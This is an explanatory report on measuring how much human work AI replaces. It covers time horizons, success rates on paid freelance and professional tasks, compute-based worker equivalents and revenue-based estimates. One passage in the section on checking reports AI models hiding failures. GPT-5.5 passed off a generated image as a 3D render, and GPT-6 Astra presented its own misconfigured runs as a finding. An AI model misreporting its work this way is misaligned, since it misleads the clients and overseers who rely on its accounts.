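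For some kinds of work, the time a task takes humans may not predict AI's success well enough for a time horizon to be useful. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, a software job's pay did not correlate with whether AI could do it, although higher-paid jobs should generally take longer. Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

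Even for software, a task shorter than the horizon isn't always worth giving to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. For other tasks, the saving depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, the AI succeeds half the time, and a person redoes the task whenever it fails. If checking takes 30 minutes, the average human time falls from four hours to two and a half. If checking takes two hours, the average stays at four.

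The saving also grows much more slowly than the horizon. An AI that succeeds at half of four-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours. If its horizon rises to 40 hours and the slope is 0.6, it succeeds at about 80% of four-hour tasks. With 30 minutes of checking per task, the average saving rises from 1.5 hours to 2.7, which is less than double for a horizon ten times as long. Longer tasks also become worth handing over, but Kwa expects an AI with a longer horizon to fail in more complex ways that take people longer to repair. To estimate the real saving, METR would need records of how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its work and finishing the job themselves.

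## Success rates on paid work

A success rate on paid work is the share of real, paid jobs that AI completes to the standard a client would accept. Like a time horizon, it measures what AI can do, but it uses jobs that somebody wanted done, and people rather than automatic tests judge the results. On the Remote Labor Index, the best-known measure of this kind, the best AI agent succeeded at 2.5% of jobs in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3% in November 2026.

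### Freelance jobs with a client's brief

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects from the freelance market. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. They contain more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's description of the test, also titled *Remote Labor Index*. The news site The Decoder reports that 358 verified freelancers supplied the projects, which are worth $144,000 in total. The average project is therefore worth about $600 and takes a person about 25 hours. A few very long projects raise the average time, so the typical project is shorter.

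Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the client provided and the work of a professional who was paid to do it. One client had a picture of an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wanted a 3D model and realistic images of the same ring with a marquise-cut stone. Another supplied only a recorded voiceover and wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

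The AI gets a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and the AI succeeds only if they consider its work at least as good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds.

| Results published | Best AI | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
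| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the latest figure and puts Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each. With only 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41.3% by about six points either way, far too little to explain the rise.

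Some of the rise came from a better testing setup. In July the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with the data company Scale AI, added a second AI that criticizes each piece of work until the first has fixed it or the budget runs out. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the budget as $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A company that used the same model with a smaller budget and no critic would probably get worse results.

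The 41.3% success rate counts every project equally, regardless of its hours or price. The share of hours completed may be similar, because the models that the Center tested by July did about as well on long projects as on short ones. A time horizon cannot summarize those models' results, because it assumes that success falls as tasks get longer. If Fable 5.2 follows the same pattern, its 99 successes represent roughly 2,500 hours of human work. Freelancers had already done the projects and been paid, so Fable 5.2 did not replace any of those hours.

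### GDPval and the same models

AI looks far more capable on OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on the kind of work they do, such as writing a legal brief or making a spreadsheet. Another expert in the occupation compares the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judges which is better or whether they are equally good. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

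In the initial 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of its comparisons. OpenAI later reported win-or-tie rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 84.9% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

This gap comes mainly from the kind of work. The scoring rules explain little of it, because both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Most GDPval tasks produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models can make by writing text and code. Many freelance projects produce a 3D model, a video or a piece of music, which the AI has to make with graphical software. The Center for AI Safety says the skills this requires are the ones "today's agents are still weakest at".

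Estimates of how much paid work AI could do therefore depend on the mix of work. If 80% of a company's jobs resembled GDPval's tasks and 20% resembled the freelance projects, GPT-5.5 would succeed at about 69% of them. If the proportions were reversed, it would succeed at about 22%.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP. They think a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields AI will affect most, and their own test covers eleven, including chip design, law and cybersecurity. That makes sense for comparing new models, but GDPval's approach is better for estimating how much of all paid work AI can do, because a test that leaves out government and real estate cannot represent the people who work in them.

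A GDPval score is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's work to a professional's or call a tie. If two equally good professionals were compared this way and graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties, each would win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. A model that scores 84.9% is therefore beating the typical professional on these tasks. It lost the other 15% of comparisons, but it may still be able to do those tasks.

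### How the pass mark decides the number

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs. In the first round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI graded the results against a rubric of what it expects from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average, but that Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

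Newer models took the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, so the best model's result is 82% if we average the rubric scores and 0% if we count finished tasks.

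A made-up example shows how much lies between those two numbers. Suppose an AI scores 95, 92, 90, 88, 85, 82, 78, 75, 70 and 65 on ten tasks, which is an average of 82. Its success rate depends on the score that counts as a pass:

| Pass mark | Tasks passed out of ten |
|---|---|
| 70 | 9 |
| 80 | 6 |
| 90 | 3 |
| 100 | 0 |

In Epoch AI's results, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as Epoch AI would expect of a contractor, but not as well as it would expect of an employee. An organization that normally hires contractors for such work would count the task as done.

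The pass mark also affects how fast AI seems to improve. If many of an AI's attempts fall just short, a modest gain in quality lets many of them pass at once. This may partly explain why the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months. An average of rubric scores would probably have risen more smoothly.

Epoch AI's zero success rate is partly a result of which tasks it kept. Before the October results, it removed a task that involved making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops each task that AI learns to do, its success rate stays near zero no matter how much work AI takes over.

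The 82% may also overstate the share of the work that AI does. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models meet the easier items on the rubric first. For example, AI can suggest promising research directions but has trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. If the last 18% of the rubric takes an employee half of the time, an AI that meets the rest saves at most half of the employee's hours, minus the time someone spends finding and fixing its mistakes.

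### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies also record how often their agents finish tasks that the companies' researchers give them. In November 2026, OpenAI said its agents finished 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure accompanied OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how agents speed up its research and where their performance is still uneven. Google published data on its internal work in the model card, or technical description, of Gemini 4 Argon.

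Naam used the two companies' data to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. When he used the best model from any company instead of matching the models, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios correspond to internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

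OpenAI's agents have a horizon of about two hours at a 50% success rate and about twelve minutes at 80%. The twelve-minute figure is consistent with the agents finishing almost half of the tasks that take two to four hours. With METR's formula, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and a slope of 0.6 give a 46% success rate on tasks of just under three hours and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the same curve, agents would succeed at about one in five tasks that take three working days. Extending the curve that far is speculative, but it shows how a company can truthfully say its AI can do three-day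 tasks when the AI usually fails at them.

Naam's ratio of 33 compares an estimate from benchmark scores with a measurement on real work, and some of the gap comes from the estimate. At a 50% success rate, METR's reported 40-hour horizon for GPT-6 Astra is only about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

The two sources also measure human time differently. METR times contractors who are new to each task, while OpenAI's figures concern work that its own researchers would otherwise do. If newcomers typically take three times as long as insiders, as in the earlier software fault example, a 40-hour task on METR's scale is a 13-hour task on OpenAI's, and the gap shrinks from 18 times to about six.

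Some of the work that researchers hand over may also be impossible, for instance because an idea doesn't work or the instructions leave out something essential. Naam lists this among the objections he answers. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible for anyone, an 80% success rate overall would require about 94% on the rest. Fitting the curve only to the possible tasks would then give an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes instead of 12. METR's tasks, by contrast, have a known solution.

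Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict. Researchers choose what to delegate, which weakens this comparison. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. If researchers start delegating the difficult three-hour problems they used to keep for themselves, the success rate on three-hour tasks can stay flat while the agents improve.

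These objections explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. METR's own tests showed the same weakness on messy work, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update mentions the growing difficulty of measuring AI's abilities. The internal figures are more relevant for estimating replaced work because they come from tasks that somebody needed done, but they cover only AI research at two companies, where the staff know how to use agents better than almost anyone.

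### Checking, hidden failures and buyers

As with time horizons, the saving depends on the cost of checking, which a success rate leaves out. Suppose a client gives a $600 project to an AI that succeeds 41.3% of the time, and hires a freelancer at full price whenever it fails. If the AI costs $150, the limit that the Center for AI Safety set for Fable 5, the average cost is:

$150 + 0.587 × $600 = $502

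The client saves money only if checking the AI's work costs less than $98, which buys about four hours at the freelancers' average rate of $24 an hour. For a $300 project, the same calculation puts the cost of trying the AI first at $326 before any checking, so the client should hire the freelancer from the start. Kan and colleagues also note that Fable 5.2 is too expensive for many tasks.

Checking AI's work can be difficult because AI sometimes hides its failures, intentionally or not. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic image of it. The image looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client would have found out only by opening the 3D file. When GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment for Epoch AI, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It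 then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Another AI is not yet a reliable checker. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. It tuned the judge to match human evaluators on older models, then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model | Share accepted by human evaluators | Share accepted by the AI judge |
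|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

A client who relied on this judge would have accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did. At least 65% of the accepted projects would have been below the professional standard, even if the judge had accepted every good one. Hong found a similar problem at Epoch AI, where models rated their own work above better work by people. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress but not for deciding which projects to pay for.

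AI work, however good, doesn't replace anyone until a client buys it. The Remote Labor Index is stronger on this point than records of AI use, because its projects are work that people pay freelancers to do. But freelancers also ask what the client meant, make changes after the first draft and take the blame for mistakes, so a client who values those things might turn down an AI whose finished work is just as good.

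AI can also replace a worker on a project where the index counts its attempt as a failure, because clients don't always want professional quality. The tree-care company might prefer a clumsy animation for $50 to a polished one for $600, and the animator would then lose the job.

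## Worker equivalents calculated from computing power

However good an AI is at a job, it can replace only as many people as there are chips to run it. A worker equivalent calculated from computing power is an estimate of that limit. Researchers estimate how much processing an AI company, or the whole world, can do in a day, then divide it by the amount that stands for one person's working day:

Worker equivalents = AI processing per day ÷ processing that stands for one worker's day

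The top of this fraction, total computing power, is easier to estimate than the bottom because chips, like robots, are physical products with sales records. The bottom is the conversion rate between computing power and workers. Nobody has measured it for work in general, so researchers have estimated it from how fast people think, how many tokens AI uses on timed tasks, how much computing a brain might do, or how many hours an AI agent can run. Depending on the method, the same chips can equal about 100,000 workers or 80 million.

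### Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI is based on chips and models that are now out of date, but the calculation is still a good example of the method.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, generated in a day. It did this in two ways:

- From hardware: OpenAI had chips equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and used about 44% of them for inference, which means running trained models. Epoch AI assumed that the chips reached only 5% to 30% of their top speed. This gives about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could generate very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
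- From use: people sent ChatGPT about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for software that calls the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion.

Epoch AI combined the two into a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. The figure of 4,000 tokens per message may be too high. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, where the average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. If ChatGPT's messages also averaged 800 tokens of output, the total from use would be about 4 trillion tokens a day, a fifth as many.

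Epoch AI again used two methods to estimate how many tokens stand for one worker. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would equal about 80 million workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may be worth less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also used METR's timed tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

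The combined median was 7 million worker equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The METR method alone has a midpoint of about 7.6 million (the geometric mean of 2.4 million and 24 million), so adding the thinking-speed method seems to have widened the range more than it moved the median.

AI chips can also run on weekends. If OpenAI's chips do 7 million days' worth of human work every day of the week, they match about 10 million people who work five days a week.

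### Dividing by a brain

Instead of counting tokens, some researchers divide AI computing power by an estimate of the human brain's computing power, often 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day. The table compares this method with the other two, using Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI.

| Conversion rate | OpenAI's daily total | One worker's day | Worker equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
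| Thinking speed | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| METR's tasks | 19 trillion tokens | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million |
| Brain | 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 116,000 |

Epoch AI rounded the last result, 116,000, to 100,000 and mistakenly called it around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million. The actual ratio is about 60. The 80 million from thinking speed is about 700 times the brain method's result, which is closer to the stated factor of 500.

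Most of that gap comes from how much computing each method assigns to a thought. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 8.4 tokens a second. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would then spend about 120 trillion FLOP per token, which is 200 to 1,200 times as much as GPT-5 uses. GPT-5 may be that much more efficient, its tokens may contain less thought, or the brain estimate may be far off. Epoch AI points out that nobody knows how many FLOP a brain performs.

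The brain method also counts 24 hours of brain-equivalent computing per day for each digital worker. A person works only eight hours a day, and correcting for this makes the same chips equal to about 350,000 workers.

### Tokens per working day in 2026

By 2026, agents were doing enough office work to provide a better basis for converting computing power into worker equivalents than contest problems or thinking speed. Figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis on its own use of Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that tasks such as building financial models cost roughly $7 to $30 in tokens for each eight hours of an analyst's work. At the firm's average price of about $1 per million tokens, that is 7 to 30 million tokens per workday.

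Those numbers are much higher than Epoch AI's because they include input tokens, while Epoch AI's 19 trillion counted only the tokens that GPT-5 generated. An agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps each time it acts, so nearly all of its tokens are input. In its later article on the compute crunch, Epoch AI assumed about 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output in coding work. At that ratio, 7 to 30 million tokens contain about 270,000 to 1.2 million tokens of output. Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens by those output figures gives about 16 to 70 million workers, which is well above Epoch AI's median of 7 million but within its range.

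Counting input tokens as output can greatly inflate the number of worker equivalents. Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and that total very likely includes input. Dividing a day's total by 240,000 tokens per workday gives about 430 million digital workers. If eight in every nine of those tokens are input, as Epoch AI assumes for Google, the count falls to 48 million. The same problem weakens a check in the 2025 calculation, where Epoch AI found its 19 trillion tokens comparable to Google's 35 trillion a day. If Google's total included input in the same proportion, Google was generating only about 4 trillion tokens a day.

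The worldwide number of worker equivalents still depends heavily on the conversion rate. Exponential View, a research newsletter, put global use at about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion a second. If one token in nine is output, AI systems generate about 48 trillion tokens a day. That equals 200 million workers at thinking speed, or 6 to 60 million at METR's rate.

Estimates for a single company also depend on the conversion rate. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. At a rate based on thinking speed, Meta had nearly four digital workers for every employee. At the most demanding METR rate, 8 million tokens a day, it had one for every nine employees.

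### Counting agents by the hour

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarize a newer Epoch AI estimate that doesn't require deciding what a token is worth. Li estimated how many AI chips could be made with the high-bandwidth memory expected to ship from 2025 to 2027, because this component limits chip production. He then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once to get the total number of agents. An agent here is one continuous session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex.

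The result is about 30 to 170 million agents running at once on today's best models. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs, so these agents would supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, enough to supply the hours of 8 billion workers. For comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers.

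The hundredfold difference between these numbers and the 7 million from 2025 does not measure growth in the digital workforce. The older estimate covers one company's chips at one time, and the newer one covers chips that manufacturers expect to ship worldwide over three years. The estimates also use different conversion rates. Li and Bye count an hour of an agent's time as an hour of a person's, but they say this ignores that agents often work much faster and that the quality of their work varies.

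The number of workers an agent equals depends heavily on the conversion method. Suppose an agent runs all week, writing 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users will accept. It equals 4.2 workers by hours, about 18 at human thinking speed, and between half a worker and five at METR's rate. A real agent would write less, because it spends part of its time reading and waiting for other software.

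The number of agents a chip can run is becoming easier to measure. A benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a computer system to find how many agents the system can run at an acceptable speed per megawatt of power. Such tests could replace the guesses about FLOP per token in the 2025 calculation, but they don't measure how much work each agent does.

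### How fast the count grows

The number of agents the world can run is growing faster than its raw computing power. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw computing power grew only 2.6× over the same year.

For every new token a language model writes, the chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation so far from memory. Much of the chip's arithmetic hardware sits idle during this step, so a chip with faster memory can serve more agents even if it does no more FLOP per second. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and by how quickly they communicate with one another, as well as by FLOP.

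If OpenAI's capacity had grown at the same rate as the world's, its 7 million digital workers would have become 32 million a year later. If it had grown at the same rate as raw computing power, the count would be 18 million. Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch estimated growth of 3.4 times a year by modeling a single Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, on Nvidia's newest chips. At that rate, the count would be 24 million.

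Better software raises the count further without any new chips. Roodman and Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8% of what it was (0.53⁴), so the same money buys about 13 times as much.

Multiplying 13 by 4.6 to estimate that the digital workforce grows 60-fold every year would count some of the progress twice, because better chips are one reason that prices fall. Prices also fall when AI companies accept lower profits, which doesn't increase the amount of work a chip can do.

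The price also falls only for a fixed level of ability, while companies keep switching to better models and giving them harder work. Harder tasks often take more steps, and Epoch AI notes that a company pays for those steps every time it runs the model. The number of digital workers as good as GPT-5 could therefore rise 13-fold in a year while the number as good as the newest model barely changes.

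Choosing a cheaper model also raises the count. Some of Apple's software engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. According to Epoch AI, this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. At thinking speed, that gives the engineer about 20 digital workers with Opus 4.7 or 100 with Kimi K2.6, although Opus 4.7 may well do more useful work. Similarly, Li estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents with Claude Fable 5 or 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

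### Valuing labor by the computing power it saves

Economic theory does offer a reason to measure labor in computing power, at least for a future in which AI can do everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which people know how to do all economically valuable work with computing power. Once there is enough of it, the economy's output becomes a simple sum. In simplified form:

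Output = *A* × (*Q* + *c*₁*h*₁ + *c*₂*h*₂ + …)

Here *Q* is the computing power in use and *A* is the value of what one unit of it produces. Each *h* is the hours people spend on one kind of work, and the matching *c* is the computing power AI would need to do one hour of it. An hour of human work adds as much to output as the computing power it saves would, so its wage tends toward *A* × *c*.

If AI needs 10 units of computing power to do an hour of bookkeeping and 1,000 units to do an hour of plumbing, a plumber's hour is worth 100 times as much as a bookkeeper's, regardless of effort. If AI would need 100 units to do all the work people do, and the economy also has 900 units of computing power, workers receive 10% of output. When computing power grows to 9,900 units, their share falls to 1%, even if their wages stay the same. In Restrepo's model, labor's share of the economy eventually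 approaches zero.

In this theory, *c* is a real conversion rate because it determines what an hour of labor is worth. Epoch AI's number is *Q* divided by a guess at *c*. But the theory has a separate *c* for every kind of work, so the same chips equal 100 times as many bookkeepers as plumbers. A count of "workers" is therefore meaningful only for a specified kind of work.

The theory requires that AI can do the work. If no amount of computing power can do a task, *c* does not exist, and the worker equivalent can't be calculated. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, describe Restrepo's predictions as being about a world with AGI and abundant computing power. In 2026 the best AI still failed at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and many jobs also require physical work.

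Even with AGI, the number of worker equivalents would not measure how many people AI had replaced. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which growth can continue without. All bottleneck work is eventually automated, but some supplementary work may stay with people because computing power is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated", as computing power goes to problems such as reducing existential risks. A billion digital workers could then be doing work that nobody did before, while most people kept their jobs.

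### One inbox, four answers

The ten clerks from the first section spent 120 hours a week, the equivalent of three full-time jobs, on the 600 emails that AI took over. Suppose one AI model uses 2,000 tokens per email, and another generates much longer reasoning and uses 20,000 to write equally good replies. Both generate 35 tokens a second. The table shows how many workers each model equals under each conversion rate.

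| Conversion rate | 2,000 tokens per email | 20,000 tokens per email |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the agent runs | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Thinking speed | 1 | 10 |
| METR's tasks | 0.03–0.3 | 0.3–3 |
| Hours the clerks spent | 3 | 3 |

The wasteful model counts as ten times as many workers under each of the first three rates, but it replaces the same three people. If an AI company released an update that did the same work with half the tokens, its digital workforce would appear to shrink by half.

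A count of worker equivalents calculated from chips stays the same even when a model wastes tokens. The same chips generate the same number of tokens either way, so a model that uses ten times as many tokens per email gets the same count while handling a tenth as many emails.

Researchers could avoid this error by measuring tokens per finished task for each new model, as the METR method does. They would also have to measure this separately for each kind of work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. A translator might produce 2,400 words a day, which GPT-5 can write in about 3,200 tokens. At 240,000 tokens per workday, a full day of translation would count as about 1/75 of a worker.

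Failed attempts also use tokens. If an AI succeeds at half of its attempts, each finished task uses twice as many tokens as one attempt, and the number of useful digital workers halves.

### Chips without customers

Worker equivalents calculated from computing power include unused capacity, which does not replace anyone. A data center built to run 10,000 agents around the clock counts as 42,000 full-time workers, even if customers never run more than 1,000 agents on it.

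Li and Bye recognize this problem and compare their estimate with what customers pay. If AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But even if only 20% of the chips they count serve paying customers at current prices, those customers would have to spend $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Some of the agents in the estimate may therefore never have work to do, though prices could also fall enough for customers to run them all for less. Estimates based on AI revenue don't count idle chips, but they need a conversion rate for dollars instead.

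So far, a shortage of computing power has looked more likely than a shortage of demand. In the article on the compute crunch, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to supply them. It calculated that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. The low figure is for requests with very long inputs, as in some agents' work, and the high figure is for ordinary short requests. That is equivalent to between 5 million and 7 billion workers, depending on which total is used and whether it is converted at METR's rate or at thinking speed.

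Even chips running at full capacity may not be replacing paid work. Half of Epoch AI's 2025 token estimate came from the number of ChatGPT messages, which include homework, recipes and health questions. GPT-5 may use as many tokens to plan a holiday as to draft a contract, and both count toward the 7 million.

### What the number could bound

The estimate of 7 million applies only to tasks that AI can already perform. Epoch AI called the calculation speculative and wrote that it would be wrong to conclude that 7 million people were about to lose their jobs, because people can do many things that AI cannot, however much computing power it has.

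Epoch AI defends its count of digital workers by arguing that as AI learns to do more of what people do, the count will come closer to the number of people AI could stand in for. It says the count would then be a lower bound on AI's economic impact, because AI will also do things that no person can. Companies would also have a strong reason to use the computing capacity, because an hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 in an engineer's pay would cost $1 to $10 in GPT-5 tokens.

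The lower bound of 7 million workers holds only if AI keeps using the same number of tokens per human hour as it moves into new kinds of work, which seems doubtful. METR's tasks are mostly software, and if management or legal work took ten times as many tokens per human hour, the same chips would equal only 700,000 workers. The falling price of AI performance could cancel out that tenfold increase in about a year. Calling the number a lower bound therefore assumes that efficiency will improve faster than the work gets harder.

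The estimate is more useful for judging whether a limited supply of chips would hold back automation. The world has several billion workers, so OpenAI's seven million digital workers could not have replaced most of them in 2025, even if the AI could do every job. But Epoch AI put the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so OpenAI could have run hundreds of digital workers for each of those employees. Even the bottom of the estimate's range, 400,000, is 40 times that staff. A shortage of chips would therefore not have kept OpenAI from handing its researchers' everyday work to GPT-5 if the model had been able to do it.

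## Revenue and spending as measures of replaced labor

An estimate of replaced labor based on an AI company's revenue excludes idle chips and counts only AI that buyers decided was worth its price. If a firm pays $100,000 a year for AI that does the work of an employee who would have cost $100,000, the payment counts as one replaced worker. Dividing an AI company's total revenue by a typical wage applies the same reasoning to all its customers.

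*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That would pay 500,000 workers $100,000 each. But if OpenAI charges only a tenth of what a person would cost, the same revenue pays for the work of 5 million people. If, also, only a fifth of the revenue replaces work that someone would have been paid to do, the number falls to 1 million.

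The calculation therefore uses two implicit conversion rates. The relative price is the cost of the AI as a share of what a person would cost for the same work. The replacement share is the part of the revenue that pays for replacing human labor.

Worker equivalents = (revenue × replacement share) ÷ (annual cost of a worker × relative price)

| Relative price | Workers if all revenue replaces paid work | Workers if a fifth of it does |
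|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 5 million | 1 million |
| 1% | 50 million | 10 million |

Neither rate appears in an AI company's accounts, and the relative price varies a lot from task to task. By Epoch AI's figures, the GPT-5 tokens for an hour of debugging cost 1% to 20% of what an engineer would be paid for it. A $150 AI attempt at a $600 freelance project costs 25% of the freelancer's price.

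Dividing the revenue from AI that replaces paid work by the yearly cost of a worker gives a useful minimum for the number of workers replaced. It is a minimum because buyers usually pay less for the AI than for the person it replaces. If a fifth of OpenAI's revenue comes from AI that replaces paid work, that revenue represents at least 100,000 workers at $100,000 each, and probably many more.

Some companies do the reverse and treat wages as revenue they could earn. Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its "total addressable market", the yearly revenue it would earn if it captured the whole market, exceeds $30 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nolan (2026) covers in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. Anthropic reportedly started from all the work that AI models could do. Valuing that work at full wages sets the relative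 price at 100%. If AI sold for a tenth of the wage, Anthropic's models could do all $30 trillion of work and the company would take in only $3 trillion.

SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* has a much smaller estimate of about $1.5 trillion in labor costs for tasks that current AI could substantially augment or automate. It counts a task only if there is evidence, such as a business saying it already uses AI for that task in production. SemiAnalysis describes the $1.5 trillion as exposed labor rather than labor that has disappeared, and most of the evidence it has collected points to augmentation.

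### Fifty billion dollars or seventy

Even the revenue figure is disputed. In September 2026, several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traces that number to information shared with investors, who wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's.

When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud provider's cut as an expense, which is gross accounting. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is net accounting. Only the $70 billion figure includes those sales in full.

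US accounting rules allow both. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the choice depends on who is the "principal" in the sale, meaning who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Two companies with the same business can choose differently.

At $100,000 per worker, counting partner sales in full (gross) instead of net raises the estimate from 500,000 workers to 700,000, although customers have bought no more AI. There is no standard correction, because the effect varies by company. Gross counting added 40% to OpenAI's revenue figure, but a source told Axios that net counting would take only about 6% to 10% off Anthropic's.

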